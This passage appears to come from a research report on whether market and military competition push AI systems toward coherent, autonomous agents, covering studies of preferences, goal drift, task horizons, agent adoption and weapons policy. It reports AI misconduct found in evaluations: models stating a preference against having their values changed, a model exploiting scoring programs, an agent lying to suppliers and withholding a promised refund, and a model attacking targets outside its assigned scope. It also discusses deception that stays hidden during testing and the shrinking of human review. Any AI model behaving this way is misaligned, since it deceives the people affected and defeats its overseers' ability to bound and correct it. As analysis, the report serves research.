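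Even if the raters were right, a less coherent system can be more effective. Humans may be less coherent than gorillas, for example, but what happens to gorillas still depends mostly on humans. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that a system's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. By that rule, a system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it scores 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% scores 30.

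### What the hot-mess measure leaves out

The paper drew sharp criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure. The measure could also count good strategy as incoherence. A strong poker player bluffs at random because predictable players lose, so her play can vary across identical hands. The researchers accepted part of the criticism and revised their blog post to say "error incoherence" throughout and to clarify that the term doesn't cover how consistent a model is when it succeeds.

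Another objection is that models reason longer on harder questions, where everyone makes more varied mistakes. Hägele and colleagues had tried to control for this by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors in the longer half were considerably more scattered. A critic replied that the questions themselves could still explain the difference, because a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them, whoever is reasoning. The experiment can't rule this out, so it is safer to treat length as a sign of scattered errors than as their cause.

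The most important objection for the argument from competition is that error-incoherence measures the scattered share of a model's error, not how large the error is. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.5 to 0.001 while its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 90%. The consistent part of its error has fallen from 0.3 to 0.0001, and the scattered part from 0.2 to 0.0009. By the paper's measure the model has become much less coherent, although its owner would consider it far more reliable.

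Sohl-Dickstein replied to the critics online, apologizing for the hastily written blog post but defending the paper. He thought we would be in a much better position if a very capable model's few remaining errors were scattered, because any goal it pursued against its training would then differ between copies and from one moment to the next. The leading companies, he said, work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. He also trusted measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superhuman systems.

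His point about pressure is probably close to right, and it limits how much competition can support either side's argument. Customers punish an agent for both consistent and inconsistent errors, and they may remove the consistent ones sooner. A freight company that finds its agent always misroutes the same chemical can add a rule that afternoon, but it can't write a rule for a mistake that has never happened before.

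His reply is weaker on deception. He argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aim would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But a model that behaved well whenever it was tested would produce that outcome only later, so its measured bias would be low. A critic also noted that bias can come from lack of ability. The small models in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they were bad at arithmetic, so their bias is little evidence about a system that could reach the bottom but prefers to go elsewhere.

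All the models date from the summer of 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

### Preferences that fit one ranking

A year earlier, researchers at the Center for AI Safety had reported the opposite trend. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question many times, with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices.

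They assumed that each outcome's utility varies a little from one occasion to the next, around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the averages, measured in units of spread, into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the gap is one unit and the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. The better such a formula predicts the choices, the closer the model comes to having a single ranking.

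The fit between the models' preferences and a utility function improved steadily with scale. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, whereas random choice would produce them in 25%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average value of their prizes, as expected-utility maximization requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

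Some of these preferences are ones the old rebuttals assume. Larger models stated a preference against being changed, giving lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But larger models also came to strongly disfavor outcomes that would give an AI power by force. Mazeika and colleagues cautioned that their results don't indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values.

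One of their findings is evidence against a consistent maximizer. They offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, and found that GPT-4o discounts the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. The pattern was clearer in larger models. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.5*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,400 in a month, because the delayed $1,400 is worth only $933 to it. But it prefers $1,400 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, by $187 to $143. If it keeps discounting this way, a year later it will switch to the $1,000, and a broker could charge it for both decisions. So a model's preferences among outcomes can become more consistent with scale even as its choices about timing become less consistent.

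Critics questioned whether the forced choices reveal preferences at all. One critic found that GPT-4o-mini chose $30 over saving a stranger's life when the options came in one order, and almost always chose the life when he reversed them. The researchers replied that a model with no preference has to pick something, and that always picking "A" is one way of being indifferent, which averaging over both orders treats correctly. That is standard practice in economics, but it seems strained for a choice between a life and $30. The same critic suggested that a model might judge each option as a piece of news. People recover from terminal illnesses every day, so hearing of one more changes little, while an unexpected $30 is a pleasant surprise. The model's answers would then be stable but reveal little about what it would do if it could save someone's life.

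Similar doubts apply to other surveys of models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked whether the cultural values that surveys assign to language models belong to the models or result from the design of the survey. They concluded that such methods need much more systematic checks.

### Does the ranking do any work?

A ranking matters for safety only if it guides what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether it does in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the forced choices and confirmed that a single ranking fits each model's choices well. On choices held back from the fitting, each model's ranking predicted its answer 94.4% of the time on average.

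They then gave the models writing tasks, such as an essay or a grant proposal abstract, and presented each as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which was which. A model that wanted its preferred outcomes in roughly the ordinary sense should have written better when a win would fund them.

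| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An added plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs, the preferred outcome made no measurable difference to the quality of the models' writing. The models had room to do better, because asking for effort improved the work. What the sponsor would fund also affected the writing, which was worse when the cause was harmful.

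This is good evidence against treating a consistent ranking of outcomes as a set of goals, though the rewards were rather weak incentives. Three of the four groups of outcomes consisted of lives saved among different nationalities, religions or animal species. A volunteer might prefer one children's charity to another and still write equally good letters for both. The experiment also tested only single pieces of writing. A preference that doesn't improve an essay could still change which of two courses of action a model chooses partway through a long task.

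Choices with consequences seem to be more informative than stated opinions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose actions whose results were uncertain. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

Models are also inconsistent when the questions are more exact. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model answers $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250, the second should have to become $100 cheaper before the person is indifferent between them. The researchers also asked the models directly how large this price cut would need to be, and compared the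 answers. They found large, persistent gaps across models and types of purchase, even though they let each item have any value and averaged repeated answers to remove random variation.

These are judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they don't contradict the finding that models rank outcomes consistently for themselves. But they are closer to the judgments a purchasing agent makes. A seller who knew that his phrasing changed how an agent valued a flight could choose the more profitable phrasing. If such agents start handling large sums, competition would give their owners a reason to fix this kind of inconsistency.

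### How long a task can be

The best-known evidence for the second property, finishing long tasks, comes from METR. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have each model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls, and *h* is the *time horizon*, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The hours are human working time. The model itself may finish much sooner.

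METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The last point estimate within the range its tasks can measure is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, because it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks.

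The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how fragile the numbers become near that limit. METR estimated a horizon of about 11 hours under one way of counting the model's cheating and over 270 hours under another, and treated neither as robust. For example, imagine a test with ten tasks longer than eight hours, where a model solves four honestly and gets credit for four more by exploiting the scoring program. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 40% of these tasks, so the curve drops below half somewhere in that range. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the curve would reach half only far beyond the longest task in the test. Reclassifying four results therefore moves the horizon from a working day to several weeks.

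Which number to use depends on the question. Cheating should count as failure when measuring what useful work the model can do. But the cheating may reveal more about what the model can accomplish against its operators' wishes, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a scoring program is itself a long and difficult task.

Longer horizons are compatible with the hot-mess results. If a model goes from completing one in ten eight-hour tasks to completing six in ten, its total error has fallen sharply, but its remaining failures can still be more scattered than before.

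### Running a shop for a year

Business simulations last longer and have no single right answer. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. No step was hard on its own, but a run could take more than 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and inventory at the end of five runs, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. But its worst run ended with less than the starting $500, and every model had runs that broke down. Typically an agent misread a delivery date, decided something had gone badly wrong, and never recovered. In one run Sonnet concluded that the business had closed, saw that the daily fee was still leaving the account, and tried to report the charge to the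 FBI. The breakdowns didn't cluster around the point where the model's memory filled up, so forgetting alone doesn't explain them.

An agent that abandons its shop to write to the FBI is far from a maximizer. Its owner would have good reason to want a steadier one, which developers have since built. In a later version of the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs reported that it also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to send. The goal came from the prompt, which told the model to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, but the model pursued it more steadily than the earlier agent had, including at the expense of people whose interests the prompt left out. This supports the defenders' claim that better agents are more goal-directed within a job, but the simulation ends after a year, so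 it can't show whether the model would retain any of the goal afterward.

### Holding on to a goal

A model that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability or may not be trying. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring a model's skills on small subtasks and using the results to predict how well it should do on the whole task. For example, suppose a model can measure and stack blocks well enough to build a tower 90 cm high. If it takes one careless measurement and builds a 60 cm tower, it has used only part of its ability. Most of the models they tested fell short of their own abilities. For a given model, the shortfall was fairly similar across tasks, and prompting the model to try harder changed it only moderately.

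Competition can be expected to close that gap between what a model can do and what it does, because customers pay for the model's full ability and get only part of it. But the prompt supplied the goal in each test, so a model that closed the gap completely would show that it fully applies its abilities to the goals it is given, not that it has goals of its own.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep an assigned goal over time. They gave agents a goal, for instance in simulated stock trading, and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue the pattern of their recent actions, as we'd expect if their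 behavior came from a collection of habits.

A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), reports that newer models largely resist this pressure in the same trading simulation. But when the researchers had a newer model take over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, with that agent's record in view, the newer model often kept drifting. An agent with a firm goal of its own would have noticed that the earlier trades didn't serve that goal and corrected course. Companies increasingly have agents take over work from one another, so this weakness could matter a good deal in practice.

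Resistance to drift can be good or bad for safety, depending on who is asking for the change. A customer wants her trading agent to ignore a stranger's email about a better investment, but to obey at once when she changes her own mind. An agent that kept its original goal in both cases would do well on a drift test, yet it would pose the danger raised in the off-switch rebuttal. Tests therefore need to include legitimate redirection as well as distraction, or developers who train for high scores may produce agents that are harder to correct.

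Some evaluations test instead whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. In September 2026 The Next Web reported on tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a fully simulated exercise, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher rate in the more capable model is a reason to doubt that demand for bounded agents will automatically produce them.

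An agent may cross such a boundary because crossing it helps with the task, because it misjudges where the boundary lies, or because it wants something the task doesn't provide. Percentages like these don't distinguish between the three causes. If the evaluators repeated the exercise with the assigned goal already achieved, an agent that had crossed the boundary only to finish its task would have no reason to cross it again, but one that wanted the access for itself might still do so.

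## What companies and customers have adopted

If agents outcompete tools, customers should be handing more of their work to agents. Usage records and business surveys can show whether this is happening. They are weaker evidence on whether competition makes agents coherent, because customers pay for finished work and rarely learn how consistent an agent's preferences are.

### How long people leave a coding agent alone

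The most detailed record is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) from Anthropic, which sells agents. It draws on whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. The researchers couldn't link the customers' calls into sessions, so they had Claude rate each call separately for risk, autonomy and human involvement.

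Anthropic timed every turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Someone who gives the agent 50 instructions a day would see a turn that long about once a month. The figure has declined somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is because the user base doubled, which brought in different kinds of sessions, and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

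Experienced users also supervise differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong, which is seldom necessary for someone who approves every action. Delegation theory predicts roughly this pattern when an owner comes to trust her agent.

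The comparison probably overstates how much individuals change. It covers only people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may only reflect the time users took to change that setting.

### Trust or better models

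The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly across model releases, whereas it should have jumped at each release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, while the product itself kept improving.

This is reasonable, but a smooth curve doesn't rule out better models as the cause, because people can take weeks to switch to a new model and learn what it can do. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, ran into this problem when they tried to measure how much each new model had raised output at a software company. Every release coincided with a steep rise in use, and a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

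Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy people give them a "deployment overhang". Its evidence includes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. But METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, so a model that did a five-hour job in half an hour would produce a half-hour turn even if users gave it all the freedom it could handle. Anthropic acknowledges the two figures aren't directly comparable.

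Anthropic's figures on its own staff are better evidence that people had been supervising agents more than they needed to. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These results come from the company's own employees, and because it sells agents, it benefits if customers conclude that they should delegate more. But if people are supervising more than they need to, agents could become considerably more autonomous without any new model, just because people change their settings.

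### Dropping step-by-step approval

Anthropic has since changed that setting for many people. In March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described a default that required users to approve every file change and command. From August 14, new sessions on its individual and team plans instead used an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, also offers an automated review mode.

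Anthropic's main reason was that users approved 97% of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the permission checks turned off. To see how much protection the requests gave, the company paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers that replaced one routine request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

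The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real customer. The study also came from the company that wanted to change the default. But a reviewer who says yes 97 times out of 100 takes time and seems to catch little, so competition will probably lead companies to drop that reviewer. Anthropic reports that business customers using the automated check ship about 25% more code changes, though those customers may differ from the rest in other ways.

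People still review plans and finished work. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. At Adobe and Nuro, two customers Anthropic names, agents work without step-by-step approval and engineers review the finished changes. Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is close to what Amdahl's law implies for work with many dependent steps, and it supports a modest version of the defenders' first step. Customers are replacing tools with agents in this kind of work, but the agents have limits and people judge the results.

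### Who sets the goal

In June, Anthropic published another study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcripts and attributed each important decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. One instruction led to around ten actions. Experts in the subject of the task handed over more work at a time, with about 12 actions per instruction compared with about five for novices.

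The study leaves out sessions that run without a person present. Anthropic says these are a substantial share of activity, so the study's figures probably understate how much people delegate overall.

Even so, a customer can let an agent work for 45 minutes without the agent having any goal that lasts longer than that. An agent with lasting goals and one with only a set of good coding habits would produce the same usage records if they finished the same jobs in the same time, just as they would earn the same rewards in training. Fewer interventions and longer turns are evidence that agents have become more reliable, but an agent can be reliable without having one stable set of preferences.

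Interruptions could be more informative, because an agent with a persistent goal of its own might return to the abandoned task afterwards, or follow the new instructions less carefully. In the February study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 5% changed the requirements. The published figures don't cover what the agent did next, but Anthropic could measure this without waiting for an incident.

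### How far agents have spread

Agents are common mainly in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. No other field made up more than a few percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstates this, since the other half of the calls came from outside software engineering. Counting calls also exaggerates software's share of deployments, because one coding job can involve hundreds of small edits.

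*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Software accounts for 90% of usage. Tools that change something, rather than only read or reason, rose from 27% of uses in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of this growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a whole computer or browser. This is the most direct evidence that customers are moving from systems that inform to systems that act. It also counts against the idea that customers will settle for agents with very narrow powers. However, some of the data are downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tool.

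The stakes are still low in most fields where agents are used. Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%), although mistakes are presumably hardest to spot in the complex ones.

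Surveys of firms give a less dramatic picture than the usage data. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. No more than about 12% of organizations were scaling up agents in any single business function. Of all respondents, 47% said their organizations were scaling chatbots, which mostly answer questions, across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents. The share reporting any effect on operating profit was 37%, about the same as the year before.

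Nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, said their organizations used it regularly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), based on a nationally representative survey, found that only 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Firm size explains only a small part of the difference, although most firms are small and the Census figure counts all firms equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers. Even 32% is far below McKinsey's figure, so McKinsey's respondents probably come from organizations that are unusually interested in AI.

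The Census series doesn't separate agents from chatbots. Its question also changed in November 2025, when it went from covering AI in "producing goods or services" to covering AI in any business function, so part of the jump at that date comes from the wording (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The AI Agent Index, a university project, covers products rather than buyers. Its 2025 edition includes 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 and 2025. The researchers rated autonomy from 1 to 5, with higher levels meaning less human involvement. Chat agents were at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5. Agents for businesses were at 1 or 2 while people were designing them and at 3 to 5 once deployed. An agent can therefore get a high rating even if its task is narrow and people chose its limits. For example, a company might decide exactly what its agent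 should do with each invoice, then leave it to process thousands without supervision.

Buyers have little information about how these products behave when something goes wrong. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the developers of only four of the 30 agents publish a safety document specific to the agent. This makes customers less likely to favor correctable systems, because they can't easily compare agents on a trait that most developers don't report.

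### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how output changed when more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub adopted AI tools. It compares each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, developers recorded about 40% more commits (saved sets of code changes). Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

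They attribute the difference to work that people still do further down the line, such as reviewing changes and launching products, and they estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. This measures how easily more of one input can replace another, and 0.25 means not very easily. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *C* is the amount of code, *H* is the human work that follows, and both start at 1.

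| Code | Human work that follows | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.80 |

Before AI, a firm that increased its capacity for review and other work after coding by half would raise its output by 16%. Once it has 2.8 times as much code, the same increase raises output from 1.24 to 1.80 times the pre-AI level, a gain of 45%. So the more code agents write, the more a firm gains by hiring reviewers, speeding up their work or removing the need for them.

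But review delays explain only part of the missing output. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in the use of new apps in their first three months. If customers don't want the extra apps, removing reviewers would only produce more apps that nobody uses. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed. It relies partly on internal data from Microsoft, which sells coding agents, though the finding that large gains in coding mostly fail to reach users wouldn't help Microsoft sell them.

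### What happened to the reviewers

Under this pressure, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for approval). The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the researchers cautiously estimate that AI use itself accounted for about a 1.5-fold increase. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

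People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how many changes each reviewed for every 100 the company used to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
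| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that went through without human review grew ninefold. Much of the added human review was approval without comment.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8% said they had more code changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects from 224 organizations working on AI. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between contributors, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run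 many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Firms are under pressure to remove reviewers, and they are doing so. It is harder to tell whether they should. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that the missing reviews weren't catching many obvious faults, or that the AI reviewer caught them instead. When people did review AI-written changes, they still found things to discuss, writing about 9% more comments and taking about 20% longer to approve them. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Review also teaches engineers how the rest of the product works, and losing that knowledge wouldn't show up in a count of reversed changes.

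The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target to meet, so it probably went further than most would. It supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and the lead author has since joined Microsoft. A firm in its position could measure the value of human review by having people check a random tenth of the changes that only the AI reviewer has approved and counting the serious faults they find. If a review costs $20 and the average serious fault costs $10,000, human review pays for itself once people catch more than one serious fault per 500 of these changes.

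## Autonomy under military competition

War looks like the hardest case for keeping people in control of AI agents, partly because a ship's crew under missile attack can't put off checking an agent's decisions, as a software company can when it reviews a sample of its agent's work a week after release. The enemy also jams the radio links that carry human orders, and trained operators are scarce. A country that limits autonomy can't be sure its enemy will do the same.

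### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers picture an attack as a loop in which a person or machine finds a target, decides to attack it and fires. They describe human control by the person's position relative to this loop.

| Position | What the person does | Example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Orders each attack | The Reaper, a drone that a crew flies by remote control | Nothing fires |
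| On the loop | Watches, and can call off an attack | The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, in its automatic mode | The gun fires |
| Out of the loop | Chooses the area and launches the weapon | The Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it | The drone attacks |

A missile flying at 700 meters a second will reach a ship 30 seconds after the ship's radar detects it 21 km away. An operator in the loop who needs ten seconds to judge each missile can approve shots at three before the first one hits, so twelve missiles at once will overwhelm her. An operator on the loop only has to catch the gun's mistakes, but she still has just a few seconds to do it. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, doubts that people can make a meaningful decision that quickly.

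Sotala also relays three reasons that the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave in 2016 for expecting governments to reduce human control further. First, remotely piloted drones need a lot of bandwidth, which limits how many can fly at once, and they depend on satellites that many countries lack and that an enemy can jam or attack. A drone submarine has to keep silent before and during combat, so it can't stay in contact. Second, the speed of air combat already pushes the limits of the human nervous system. Third, operating drones is mostly monotonous, which leads to accidents, and the crews are expensive to train and pay.

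Operators' boredom and wages are reasons to automate flying an aircraft, but not necessarily the decision to attack. An autopilot can circle for twenty hours and alert a person when there is something to decide. The need to act quickly and the risk of losing communications are reasons to automate the decision to attack as well.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which quotes the definition. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon again left that phrase undefined. The directive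 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request the operator's input. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and the Pentagon must be able to deactivate any AI system that shows unintended behavior. In this report's terms, the Pentagon is asking for bounded and correctable agents.

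Under the Pentagon's directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment, not people. So the Pentagon waives the review mainly where waiting for a person would defeat the weapon's purpose, as Gwern's argument about bottlenecks would suggest.

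On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on September 3, apparently without a public replacement.

The think tank CNAS (2023) calls the undefined phrase a centerpiece of the US position in UN discussions on autonomous weapons. Many campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed these weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a few military powers can block an agreement that most other countries want.

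### Is the Pentagon sliding toward full autonomy?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern forecast that the Pentagon would move toward fully autonomous drone warfare to stay ahead of Russia and China, whatever it promised about keeping a person in the loop. He pointed to a shortage of drone pilots and to signs that operational pressure was leading the remaining pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny. He also thought the Pentagon had begun to retreat from its promises by 2019, when its papers discussed weapons that people could audit afterwards and ethical principles such as being "equitable". The last example is weak because the principles the department adopted in 2020 also include "governable", which requires that people be able to deactivate a misbehaving system.

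The written policy hardly changed between 2012 and 2023, and its wording on human judgment stayed the same, according to CNAS. The evidence from 2026 fits Gwern's forecast much better. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but didn't publish. According to the doctrine, a person currently initiates actions, but in future systems AI could initiate them while a person monitors, which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But it warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it still holds commanders responsible for what happens.

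A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, said that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is hard to reconcile with a Phalanx in automatic mode, unless the official doesn't count its older software as AI. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Both the forecast and the denial can look right, depending on the definition.

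Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since pushed for faster adoption. In a memo signed on September 28, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delaying counter-drone systems alongside the risk of using them, though ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* notes that the memo did not change the rules on operational use. Two days later he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan is to establish it by October 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says it is still a concept and may need new powers from Congress. By December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

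Gwern seems to have been right about the direction of change, but how far practice has moved is harder to judge because the Pentagon discloses little about which weapons have gone through the review.

### When the stop order can't arrive

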